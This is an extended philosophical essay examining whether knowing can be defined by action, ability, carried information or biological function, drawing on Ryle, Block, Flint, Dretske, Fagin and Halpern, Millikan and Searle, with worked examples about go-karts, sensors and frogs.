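Ryle argued against intellectualism with a regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering some fact about how to do it. Considering a fact can also be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require considering another fact, and so on without end. In 1975 Carl Ginet replied that people use facts without considering them. Someone who turns a knob and pushes a door uses her knowledge that this opens it, but she need not put that fact to herself in words or thoughts. Later versions of the regress replace "considering" a fact with "using" it. Stanley answers that if using a fact takes know-how, then using know-how should take more know-how, so Ryle's view would also lead to a regress.

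This matters for Hetherington because he uses Ryle's regress to answer the most natural objection to his account, which is that it reverses cause and effect. According to the objection, the woman can answer "126" only because she already knows the sum. Hetherington replies that if intelligent action never needs a separate piece of knowledge-that to guide it, there is no need to suppose one behind her answer. He acknowledges that he is assuming Ryle was right. If Ginet's door example is a good reply to the regress, Hetherington's account may still be true, but he needs another argument for it.

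### Wanting, hiding and teaching

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected to behaviourist definitions of wanting on the grounds that what a person does to get something also depends on his other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream cone will take one he is offered only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour in return. Block adds that the same is true of belief. Mika, who knows the garden is in Okayama, will go there if she wants to see it, stay at home if she hates gardens, and tell people it is in Hiroshima if she wants to keep the crowds away. Her knowledge is the same in each case, so it is neither a set of actions nor a fixed disposition to perform them.

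Someone might try to repair the second claim by writing the desire into it, and Block shows what that does. He represents a disposition as a list of conditionals about inputs and outputs, and a capacity as a similar list that also mentions internal states:

Disposition: if input i, then output o

Capacity: if internal state s and input i, then output o

So we could say that if Mika wants to tell the truth and someone asks her where the garden is, she says "Okayama". This conditional is true even while she is misleading tourists. But it describes what she can do, which is the third claim, and it uses "wants" to explain "knows". A strict behaviourist can't accept that, because they hoped to define all mental words by behaviour, but someone who thinks knowledge is an ability doesn't need to avoid mental words.

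Hilary Putnam objects that people can have a mental state and conceal it completely. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)* retells his story of the super-spartans, who feel pain as much as anyone but have learned to suppress every wince and cry. In a more extreme version, the people never even talk about pain. They have pain but no disposition to show it, so pain is neither behaviour nor a disposition to behave. Knowledge can be concealed in a similar way. A spy who knows where some documents are may be so well trained that nothing would induce her to reveal their location. Her silence counts against the first two claims but not against the third, because she could still lead her own side to the documents if she chose.

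Putnam's example of pain also works in reverse, since a perfect actor could behave exactly as if he were in agony and feel nothing. Knowledge is much harder to fake this well. A man who pretends to know the way to the garden has to name the right city however people word the question. If someone feeds him the answers through an earpiece, he soon knows them himself. Block similarly says that a system that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent.

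The third claim has more trouble with people who teach skills they can't perform. Pat is a ski instructor who has taught complicated stunts for years, including to students who went on to compete in the Olympics, but has never been able to do them himself. John Bengson and Marc Moffett think he obviously knows how to do them. Farkas (2018) reports in *Know-How and Non-Propositional Intentionality* that 81 percent of the people Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright surveyed agreed. But Alva Noë thinks most people would say the opposite if the story were told in a suitable way, and Ellen Fridland finds it obvious that a gymnastics coach who can't do a standing layout on the beam doesn't know how to do one.

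Part of the disagreement may be about English. Farkas translated the sentence about Pat into her native Hungarian in two ways. It seemed true to her with a construction like "knows how to do" and false with one like "knows to do", which implies being able to. French and Italian speakers told her that the equivalent of "knows to do" in their languages would not fit Pat either. *Abilities and Know-How Attributions* (2012), by Ephraim Glick, defends the view that know-how is ability by distinguishing two sorts of ability. Many philosophers also distinguish a general ability from the chance to use it here and now. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but on this view she keeps the general ability. This distinction doesn't help with Pat, who never had the general ability.

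If Pat does know how to do the stunts, then knowing how to do something is not the same as being able to do it, doing it, or being disposed to do it. But knowing a *fact* could still be an ability. Pat knows, for example, that a skier must lean forward before the jump, and he can tell a pupil so, spot a pupil who leans back, and answer questions about why it matters. These are the kinds of ability Hetherington has in mind. The example counts only against the much cruder view that knowing facts about a stunt requires being able to perform it.

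### The machine that looks up its replies

The cases so far give little reason to reject the third claim, because each is about someone who knows something but doesn't show it. Block wanted a case of the opposite kind, in which something behaves in all the right ways but has no mind.

Block first considers a behaviourist definition of intelligence that relies on a human judge, and objects that human judges are easy to fool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and grants the behaviourist that we can somehow define a "sensible" reply. On this improved definition, intelligence is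 the capacity to reply sensibly to anything someone might say.

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. Its programmers write out every possible typed conversation that lasts up to an hour and keep the ones in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the person answers, it searches for one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It can discuss gardens, grief or tax law as well as anybody, but Block thinks it has about as much intelligence as a toaster and that the intelligence in its replies is its programmers'.

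Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose, for illustration, that a person could say any of 1,000 things at each of 30 turns. The machine would have to store at least 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't undermine Block's argument, because a definition has to be right about possible cases as well as actual ones. But any real machine that talked this well would have to do something cleverer than look up whole conversations, so good conversation could still be strong evidence of intelligence.

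Block was writing about intelligence. Sensible replies can be false, so to apply his example to knowledge, we should suppose that the programmers kept only conversations in which the machine's side is also true. Whether the machine then knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama is less obvious than whether it is intelligent. It is perfectly reliable, and its answer is "Okayama" because programmers who knew the facts put it there. Looking up the answer doesn't rule out knowledge either, since a child who has memorised a list of capitals knows them, at least in the teacher's relaxed sense.

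But the machine's replies about which city the garden is in and which train to take come from separate entries on a very long list, and nothing in the machine connects them. If Mika learned that the garden had moved to Hiroshima, that one change of mind would alter everything she said about trains, hotels and castles. To change the machine's answers in the same way, the programmers would have to rewrite every affected entry. No single state explains why all the machine's answers agree about Okayama, apart from the state the programmers were in when they made the list. That is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to say that the programmers know where the garden is and the machine does not.

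If so, the example refutes the first two claims, and also the third if "ability" means only a capacity to produce the right outputs for any inputs. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* resists the argument. It agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One might add in its support that the machine's list can't include yesterday's news. Block could let the programmers update the list every morning, but then the machine would depend even more plainly on other people's knowing things.

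### Moving a go-kart

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Alex Flint (2021) looks for a definition of knowledge at the level of physics, so that others can test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of the world. He starts from the idea that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action.

Flint noticed that a system becomes less flexible as it learns. For example, a computer might search the sky for a satellite with only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As observations come in, it commits to one position, and just before it transmits, its success depends heavily on the satellite being there. Flint suggests measuring knowledge by this dependence.

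The test is to "kidnap" the system. One go-kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering in advance. A simpler go-kart drives straight ahead until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. As each enters a right turn, we freeze the world, swap the right turn for some other stretch of track, and see how much worse the kart does there than if it had approached that stretch in the ordinary way. If T(e) is a kart's time on stretch e when it approaches normally, and T(e₀ → e) is its time on e when we move it there from e₀, then a simple version of the measure is

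K = average over e of [T(e₀ → e) − T(e)]

The numbers in this table are invented, and e₀ is always the same right turn.

| Kart | Moved to | Normal approach | After the move | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Left turn | 6 s | 10 s | 4 s |
| Planning | Sharper right turn | 7 s | 8 s | 1 s |
| Planning | Straight | 3 s | 4 s | 1 s |
| Reactive | Left turn | 12 s | 12 s | 0 s |
| Reactive | Sharper right turn | 14 s | 14 s | 0 s |
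| Reactive | Straight | 5 s | 5 s | 0 s |

The planning kart loses 2 seconds on average, so K = 2, while the reactive kart loses nothing, so K = 0. K measures how much a kart's driving relies on the track being a certain way. It does not measure how well the kart drives, since the planning kart takes the left turn faster than the reactive one even after the move. The reactive kart does not rely on the track being any particular way, and its K would still be 0 if it also recorded all its sensor readings on a hard drive that it never consulted.

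The test is ingenious, but a high score is not enough for knowledge. Suppose the reactive kart hits a stone just before the right turn, and the stone jams its steering to the right at an angle that happens to take it round the turn. If we move it to a left turn, it crashes, though it would have coped if it had started there without hitting a stone. It therefore scores highly, but it doesn't know the shape of the turn, just as William didn't know how his coin would land. A kart that had misjudged the turn would also do worse on most other stretches, and so would also score highly. To exclude it, we would have to add at least that the kart does well where it actually is, but the jammed kart meets that condition too.

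### The chart on the seabed

Flint offers a counterexample to his own definition, in which a ship sinks with its crew's accurate chart on board. No action depends on the chart, so the kidnap test detects no knowledge. Yet anyone who had gone aboard could have watched an accurate chart take shape. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the chart is knowledge just because nobody used it afterwards, and he concludes that his definition is a guide to what knowledge is, not a final account of it.

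Readers of the post suggested several ways to resolve this problem. Flint had said that the unused chart contains knowledge but the unused hard drive on the go-kart does not. One commenter replied that the same reasoning applies to both, since we could take out the hard drive and find accurate records on it. The commenter proposed that a thing can contain knowledge in two senses, either regardless of whether anybody can get at it, or for a particular agent, to the extent that the agent can easily get at it and use it. The sunken chart contains knowledge only in the first sense, as does the hard drive as far as the kart is concerned. The two also differ in how much effort they take to use, because a sailor can steer by a chart at once, while someone with the raw sensor readings would first have to work out the shape of the track.

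This seems to be the right distinction, and another comment tries to make the second sense exact. Knowledge about a coastline accumulates in a parchment, accessibly for a helmsman, to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coastline by looking at the parchment and not at the coast. The comment lists what it takes for him actually to be using it:

- Changing the parchment would change how he steers.
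- Without it, he would reach the village on time in fewer of the ways the world might be.
- While he has it, seeing the coast as well would help him little.
- If he didn't have it, seeing the coast would help him a lot.

If nobody is using a chart, we ask whether a helmsman *would* use it in this way after some small change, such as putting it on his ship. The comment acknowledges a problem with this test that it cannot solve. A helmsman on the other side of the world would have no use for the chart even if we gave it to him, so we would also have to change his destination, and it is unclear how much we can change before we are describing somebody else's knowledge. A chart in code raises the same problem. If we may also give him the key, the chart is accessible to him, but some of what he needs was in the key.

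A third comment avoids some of this by thinking about access as an economist would. A medieval smith wants to treat his iron differently depending on its composition, but if he can't tell two compositions apart, he has to do the same thing with both. A piece of paper with a different mark for each composition removes that restriction, provided he can read it. The paper gives him more plans to choose from even if he never touches the iron, so nobody has to wait to see what he does to find out whether he has access. This is close to an ability account.

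### How far abilities help

According to one diagnosis, the problem with defining knowledge by action alone is that it identifies knowledge with the performance rather than with the state that explains the performance. This diagnosis fits most of the cases. The sleeping Mika, the silent spy and the crew with their unused chart have the state without the performance, while Block's machine and the jammed go-kart have the performance without the state that would normally explain it.

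Ability accounts avoid the first half of this problem. An ability can go unused for a lifetime, so the spy and the sleeper are not counterexamples. On these accounts, the ship's crew knew the shape of the coast while they lived, because they could draw it, steer by it and warn others off the rocks. The chart has no abilities and so knows nothing, though a diver who brought it up could learn from it. This seems sensible, since people speak of the knowledge in a chart or a library, but nobody says that the chart knows where the headland is.

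Block's look-up machine is a problem for Hetherington's view that knowing is a potential for suitable actions "however this is realised or grounded", because the machine has much the same potential as a person, grounded in a list. Hetherington can accept that the machine knows, or he can require more of the ability. Ryle suggests one such requirement. He denied that a well-regulated clock is intelligent, because an intelligent agent must regulate its own actions. Farkas goes further and reserves "practical knowledge" for abilities that people have developed by reflecting on how to succeed. Hyman requires the knower to act *for the reason that* the garden is in Okayama, and it is doubtful that a look-up machine does anything for a reason. All these additions exclude the machine, but they do so by specifying where the ability comes from or how it works, so they no longer define knowing by what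 a system can do.

Stanley's version of intellectualism is closer to Hetherington's view than the labels suggest. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) rejects the picture of factual knowledge as contemplative and calls it a state "implicated directly in action". Both sides can therefore agree that knowing is a lasting state that shows itself in action. They disagree about whether to describe that state by its content or by what it enables someone to do.

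Suppose we take the wheels off the planning go-kart but leave its camera running. It still computes the shape of the turn ahead but cannot move. It scores zero on Flint's test because it does equally badly on every stretch of track. An ability theorist can say that, like the pianist who lost her arms, it still has the general ability to take the turn. But the reactive kart can also get round the turn, by hitting the wall and correcting, without first estimating the turn's shape. With its wheels back on, the planning kart could take the turn without hitting the wall, because it has an estimate of that shape from its camera that would guide the steering.

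## Whether knowing can be defined by the information a system carries

The planning kart's estimate helps it round the turn only because the estimate depends on the track. If the track bent left instead of right, the camera would produce a different estimate. Some philosophers and engineers have hoped to define knowledge by this dependence alone, regardless of what the kart does next. They say the estimate carries information about the track, as the needle of a fuel gauge carries information about the fuel in the tank.

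Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) summarises the best-known theory that defines knowing by the information a system carries, a theory he had set out in a book two years earlier. Jaeger (2004) counts it among the most influential externalist accounts of knowledge.

### Dretske's definition

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1, and Pr(s is F | k) < 1

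Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. The needle carries the information that there is some fuel left if, given its position, the probability that there is fuel is 1. What the receiver already knows can make a signal carry more information. For example, a chess player may know that her opponent's knight must be on one of two squares, because other pieces occupy every other square it could have moved to. If she then learns that it is not on one of those two, she can work out that it is on the other.

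The probabilities have to reflect a lawful connection. Suppose the thermometer in Mika's room reads 22 degrees, and Ken's room next door happens to be at 22 degrees too. The thermometer carries information about Mika's room because it would not read 22 unless her room were at that temperature. It carries no information about Ken's room, because the match there is a coincidence.

Dretske then defines perceptual knowledge as belief that the relevant information causes or sustains. He uses an example to explain how information can cause a belief. A friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend is at the door, you know it. If any knock would have made you believe it, you don't know, even if your friend did use the pattern. The knocking also frightens a fly off the door, but any loud knocking would have done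 that, so the information didn't cause the fly to leave.

This definition gives the right results for several cases of justified true belief without knowledge. Smith's evidence left open the possibility that Jones would not get the job, so it did not carry the information that the man who would get it had ten coins in his pocket. Henry's view of the real barn was just like the view he would have had of a barn front, so it did not carry the information that the building was a barn.

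Like reliabilism, the definition doesn't require the believer to have reasons, and Dretske wanted it to allow that a frog or a dog might know things. The believer doesn't even have to be reliable on the subject. A man who would believe anyone who told him there were elephants in the yard still knows they are there when he sees them.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Suppose we lowered the required probability to 0.9. A signal might then make it 0.91 probable that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama and 0.91 probable that it is open today. The signal would carry both pieces of information, but the probability that both are true could be as low as 0.91 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.82. In that case, it would not carry the information that the garden is in Okayama and open today. Dretske finds this result unacceptable.

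He also wants information to survive copying, a requirement he calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. Suppose that each guidebook in a series copies the garden's address from the one before, with a 0.99 chance of copying it correctly, and that later mistakes never correct earlier ones. The tenth copy is right with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, and the eleventh with probability 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.895. If carrying information required a probability of at least 0.9, the eleventh copy would not carry the information about the address, even though each copying step meets that threshold.

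Any threshold below 1 would also be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know, before looking, that it is red. Better odds don't seem to make this knowledge, since the holder of one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets does not know before the draw that she will lose.

In *Probability and information*, Suppes replied that almost nothing in real life meets this standard. A Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, yet it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveyed no information. Dretske had written that a boiler attendant who looks at the pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answered that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, since physicists have long accepted that every measurement has some error. The other arguments did not trouble him, because two claims together are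 ordinarily less certain than either alone, and people expect information to decay as they copy it.

Dretske responds that anyone who calculates a probability has to treat some things as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could in principle go as soft as putty, but an engineer calculating the meter's accuracy ignores this possibility, just as a cook ignores dust when he says the refrigerator is empty. Dretske calls the things held fixed "channel conditions", and the probability has to be 1 only given those conditions. He admits that deciding which conditions to hold fixed is partly a practical matter, and says the same is true of deciding what people know.

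That deals with the spring, but it works less well for the Geiger counter, which misses particles even when working normally. One could say that a gauge reading of 100 carries only the information that the pressure is between 95 and 105. But errors usually follow a bell curve, which never reaches zero, so even this range is not certain unless we ignore the largest errors.

Suppes seems right that information can be partial, since people often speak of it that way. Dretske may still be right that knowledge takes more than a high probability, since someone with one ticket in a large lottery seems not to know that it will lose, however likely that is. But his theory then needs a rule for which possibilities to ignore, much as reliabilism needed a rule for which cases count towards a process's reliability.

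### Truth in every possible situation

*The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's probabilities into modal logic, the logic of what is possible and what must be true. Computer scientists had reached a similar definition in a different way in the 1980s. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses used it to analyse networks of computers that send one another messages, and it is the basis of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the 1995 textbook they wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) applies it to any system made of parts, which might be sensors, robots or people.

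At any moment each part is in some local state. A complete situation, which they call a global state, consists of all the local states together with the state of the environment. The definition is:

Part i knows p in situation s if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which i has the same local state as in s.

Take a sensor that can show only COLD or WARM.

| Situation | Room | Sensor |
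|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Cold | COLD |
| s₂ | Warm | WARM |
| s₃ | Warm | COLD |

If the sensor never fails, only s₁ and s₂ are possible. When it shows COLD, the situation must be s₁, so the sensor knows that the room is cold. Now suppose the sensor can stick, which makes s₃ possible too. The sensor shows COLD in both s₁ and s₃, but the room is warm in s₃, so the sensor no longer knows that the room is cold, even in s₁. When it shows WARM, it still knows that the room is warm.

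Fagin and colleagues also define a group's implicit knowledge as whatever is true in every possible situation in which all the members have the same local states as they do now. If one sensor shows whether a room is above 18 degrees and another shows whether it is below 20, the two can implicitly know that it is between 18 and 20, although neither knows this by itself. This definition is one way to make sense of a company whose staff and files together contain a fact that no employee could state.

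The definition lets engineers prove what a given design allows its parts to know. Suppose Alice sends Bob a greeting over a line that may be down. If Bob receives it, he knows the line is up. Alice doesn't know whether the line is up, but she knows that either it is up and Bob knows this, or it is down and Bob doesn't know this. Fagin and colleagues show that Alice couldn't have this kind of knowledge about a fact such as whether it is raining in San Francisco if she and Bob first observe the weather independently, never forget anything, and communicate in a way that the weather cannot affect.

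### Robots with provable knowledge

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence that states the fact, or can derive one from other sentences it stores. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) called this a very limited conception and proposed looking instead at how the machine's state relates to the state of its environment over time. In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out that knowledge in this sense obeys S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even if the machine stores no sentences.

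Rosenschein and Kaelbling used the idea to build robots. The designer describes in logic what the robot should know and do, and a program turns the description into a digital circuit. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short account of the method on the University of Oxford's computer science site, says the resulting machine responds within a provable time limit and contains no symbolic expressions.

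A simple robot, of a kind later researchers have used as an example, shows how a circuit can replace talk of knowledge. The robot starts at position 0 on a track, moves one step at a time, and checks its position after each step. It must stop at position 2, 3 or 4, but its position sensor may be wrong by one step in either direction. The designer wants the robot to stop as soon as it knows it is at one of those positions.

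- If the sensor reads 2, the robot may be at 1, so it doesn't know.
- If the sensor reads 3, the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, so it knows.
- If the sensor reads 4, the robot might seem to be at 5. But at position 4 the sensor reads at least 3, so a robot that stops at such readings never gets to 5.

The designer's instruction is therefore equivalent to "stop if and only if the reading is at least 3". A circuit can do this with one comparison, and the designer can prove that the robot always stops in the zone.

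The robot's knowledge depends partly on its program. If it ignored readings of 3 and 4, a later reading of 4 would not rule out position 5. The designer must therefore work out the program and the robot's knowledge together, which becomes very hard in systems with many parts. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, reduce the search for a program to a series of automatic checks.

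The proof also depends on the list of possible situations. If mud on the sensor can cause an error of two steps, the robot may be at position 1 when the sensor reads 3, and may stop too soon. Dretske's channel conditions raise the same difficulty, but here the designer at least has to write down her assumptions.

### Knowing too much

If p is true in every situation in which a part has a certain local state, then so is everything that follows from p. On this definition, each part therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Even the two-state sensor knows Fermat's last theorem and every other theorem of mathematics, because theorems are true in all situations.

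By this definition, the sensor also knows what it doesn't know. When a sensor that can stick shows COLD, it doesn't know that the room is cold. The same is true in every other situation in which it shows COLD, so the sensor knows that it doesn't know the room is cold.

People are not like that. A citizen who had not yet heard of Lincoln's assassination would be in the same local state as he was while Lincoln was alive. So on the possible-situations definition, he did not know that Lincoln was President even while Lincoln was alive. We can avoid this result by leaving assassinations off the list of possible situations, but then the list would exclude something that actually happened.

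The sensor needs no belief either. Fagin and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their notion of knowledge "external" and saying that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of it. The notion is meant for designers, who want to know everything that follows from a COLD reading, so the extra knowledge it attributes to the sensor does no harm. But as an account of what knowing is, the definition includes far too much. A stone expands slightly as it warms, so its size guarantees that its temperature is within certain limits, and by this definition the stone would know that.

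### Maps, rocks and data recorders

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives a practical reason for wanting a physical definition of knowledge. If a robot vacuum cleaner were building a detailed model of the psychology of the people in the house, he would want to find out before it acted on the model.

He first considered resemblance. On this proposal, knowledge accumulates on a ship because the chart its crew are drawing looks more and more like the coast. But the crew could store the same chart as a computer file, and nothing in the computer's memory would have the shape of a coast. We could say the file resembles the coast under a suitable code, but if we may choose any code, almost anything resembles the coast.

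Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how a thing represents the world. It measures how much less uncertain we are about one variable once we learn another. If H is the uncertainty about a variable in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, then

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Suppose the room is cold or warm with equal probability, and the sensor is right nine times in ten. The four combinations have these probabilities:

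| | Sensor shows COLD | Sensor shows WARM |
|---|---|---|
| Room is cold | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Room is warm | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The uncertainty about the room and the uncertainty about the sensor are 1 bit each. The uncertainty about both together is about 1.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. A perfect sensor would score 1 bit, and one that always showed COLD would score 0. But a sensor with its wires crossed, which showed COLD whenever the room was warm and WARM whenever it was cold, would also score 1 bit, because anyone who knew about the wires could use it to tell whether the room was warm.

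The measure also gives only the amount of information. Dretske points out that we can average how much information messages carry, but not their content. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

Flint's main objection is that mutual information is nearly everywhere. Light reflected off people and buildings leaves tiny traces on whatever it hits, so even a rock orbiting the Earth accumulates an enormous amount of mutual information with human affairs. He tried to exclude the rock by counting only digital states, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory. But this restriction still includes a computer that records all its camera footage and does nothing with it.

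*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* puts such a recorder on the simple, reactive go-kart. To work out the scores, suppose the next turn has four equally likely shapes, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty, and ten spectators each wave a red or blue flag at random, which gives another 10 bits.

| Kart | What it stores | Mutual information with the track and flags |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The shape of the turn | 2 bits |
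| Simple, with a recorder | The shape of the turn and all the flags | 12 bits |
| Simple, without a recorder | Nothing | 0 bits |

The kart with the recorder scores six times as high as the planning kart, though it still drives into the wall, and more spectators would raise its score further.

Processing data cannot raise the score either. If a model M depends on the world only through the data D, then

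I(world; M) ≤ I(world; D)

An astronomer seems to learn something when she works out an accurate theory of a planet's orbit from a year of readings, but she gains no mutual information with the world by doing so. If she then deletes the readings, she may well lose some.

Dretske regards this kind of loss as essential to thinking. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard the size, angle and colour of the particular A in its input. If it just passed on everything it received, it would have recognised nothing. A person who glances round a room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28. Her experience contains that information, but she hasn't yet extracted it by counting.

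One of Flint's readers defended mutual information and accepted that rocks know things, but suggested a separate notion of *actionable* knowledge, for facts represented simply enough for an agent to act on. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes, which are codes that nobody can feasibly reverse, would have knowledge that was not actionable. Flint doubted that simplicity was enough. Marks on a piece of wood that record where the moon was each night are very simple, but they are much less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics. He seems right because, as with the sunken chart, what someone can do with a record also depends on who is reading it.

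### The frog that snaps at pellets

Information in Dretske's sense is always true. He says false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. Beliefs, however, can be false, so a theory that defines knowledge as a kind of belief has to explain how a state can be wrong.

Philosophers usually discuss this with the example of a frog. Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things. When they fire, the frog snaps and usually catches a fly. It also snaps at a small pellet thrown past it. The cells' signal does not carry the information that there is a fly, since pellets also produce it. At best it carries the information that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the pellet. On that reading the frog has made no mistake, although we would like to say that it mistook the pellet for a fly.

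Dretske argued in 1981 that a state means what it developed to carry information about. A patch of blue ink on a map means water, even when the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place, because mapmakers use blue to carry that information. Likewise, when a child who has learned to recognise birds sees an airplane and says "bird", the child's state still means "bird", because it developed to carry information about birds. Dretske considered the objection that a child who learns to recognise water might really be learning to recognise oxygen, which water always contains. He replied that we can test this with other things that contain oxygen, such as rust and air, which the child doesn't call "water".

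Jerry Fodor objected that the child would also have said "bird" during the lessons if the teacher had shown her an airplane. By Dretske's test, she therefore seems to have learned to recognise birds-or-airplanes, which would make her right about the airplane. Correcting her about airplanes would not remove the problem, because the teacher could not correct her about everything she might ever take for a bird.

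Ruth Millikan proposed in the 1980s that error depends on biological function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A heart that doesn't pump fails to do what it is supposed to do. The frog's signal guides its tongue, and snapping kept earlier frogs alive only when the signal coincided with food. The signal is therefore supposed to coincide with food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. A signal could have this function even if it were usually wrong, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though most never do.

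Dretske tied function more closely to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a tone sounds, and pressing a lever during the tone brings food. With practice, the state comes to make the rat press the lever because it indicates the tone. Indicating the tone is then the state's function, and if the state occurs in silence, the rat has misrepresented its surroundings. An inherited reflex like the frog's would not count as a belief on this account, since what the state indicates has not shaped the individual frog's behaviour. But the account would fit a robot whose predictions change when they turn out to be wrong.

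On either account, function depends on history, so Swampman's states have no functions when he first appears. Function also leaves it unclear what the frog's signal is about. Fodor pointed out that if every small, dark, moving thing in a pond is a fly, a frog that snaps at flies will eat the same meals as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Millikan says that the signal means food, because food kept frogs alive. Karen Neander says that it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system detects. If Neander is right, the signal was correct about the pellet, even though the frog got nothing to eat. Function therefore explains how a state can be wrong, but it doesn't always determine what the state is about. This is easier to determine for a thermometer, because someone designed it to measure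 temperature.

### Information, use and function together

Suppose we combine these ideas. A system would then know p if p is true and the system has an internal state that meets three conditions:

1. Information: the state varies reliably with whether p is true.
2. Use: the system's behaviour depends causally on the information the state carries.
3. Function: evolution, learning or design has given the state the job of carrying information about p.

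Each condition excludes something the other two would allow. The go-kart's recorder carries information about the next turn, and its function is to carry that information, but the kart doesn't use it. A wooden door swells in damp weather and sticks. Its size carries information about the damp and affects whether the door opens, but indicating damp is not the door's function, so its size never misrepresents the weather.

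In the remaining case, a laboratory experimenter throws a hundred pellets past a frog, followed by one fly, and the frog snaps at the fly and eats it. The frog's signal performs the function Millikan assigns it, the frog uses the signal, and there really is food. But in that laboratory a pellet would have produced the same signal, so the frog, like Henry among the barn fronts, doesn't know that there is food in front of it. Millikan's account of function does not require reliability, so knowledge needs the information condition as well.

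Under the combined standard, the sensor also doesn't count as knowing Fermat's last theorem, because none of its states has the function of carrying information about the theorem. By the same standard, an engineer who can read a fact off a machine's internal states has shown that the information is there, but she still has to find out whether the machine uses it.

The information condition requires only reliability, whereas Dretske requires a probability of 1. Suppes's gauges and Geiger counters can therefore meet this condition, but the lottery ticket becomes a problem again. A machine that predicted "this ticket will lose" from the number of tickets sold would nearly always be right. If it had been built to make and act on such predictions, it would come close to meeting all three conditions, though we would not say that it knew which tickets would lose.

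An ordinary thermostat is a harder case, because it clearly meets the standard. A metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, which switches on the heating, and its makers put the strip there for that purpose. Few people would say that it literally knows the room is cold. Dretske himself finds "the traces of mentality" in thermometers and radios, and thinks people differ from them in how elaborately they process and use information.

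Part of the difference is that the thermostat's state does one thing, whereas what Mika knows about the garden can combine with anything else she knows. If she hears that the railway line is closed, she can work out that she will need a bus to get there. The standard doesn't require this, but it could. Mika can also say why she thinks the garden is in Okayama, and there is something it is like for her to remember walking there, but it is much less clear whether knowing requires either of those.

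## Whether knowing requires consciousness or the ability to give reasons

A thermostat presumably feels nothing when a room gets cold, and it cannot say why it has switched the heating on. Some philosophers would say it knows nothing because it has no experience, and others because it cannot give reasons. People usually have both experience and the ability to give reasons, so we need unusual cases to tell which of them matters for knowledge.

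### Searle's connection principle

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, John Searle (1990) argues that a state is mental only if it could be conscious, where consciousness means felt awareness. He calls this the connection principle and directs it at cognitive scientists, who often explain how people see and speak by appealing to rules that nobody can become aware of following. If he is right, and knowing where a garden is involves a mental state about the garden, then something that could never be conscious cannot know where the garden is.

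Searle accepts that there are unconscious beliefs. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The man's nerve fibres also have a fatty coating, myelin, which is just as unconscious as his belief, but the coating is not a mental state. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), explains the difference in seven steps:

1. Some states really are about something, and others only behave as if they were. Water running downhill "tries" to reach the bottom, but it has no thoughts about the bottom. Only states that really are about something are mental.
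2. Unconscious beliefs really are about something. The sleeper literally believes that Denver is the capital.
3. Every such state presents its object in one way and not another, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same stuff.
4. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, never amount to an aspectual shape.
5. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurons and what they are doing.
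6. An unconscious belief can therefore have an aspectual shape only by being a possible conscious thought with that shape.
7. So the sleeper's belief consists in features of his brain that can cause such a thought.

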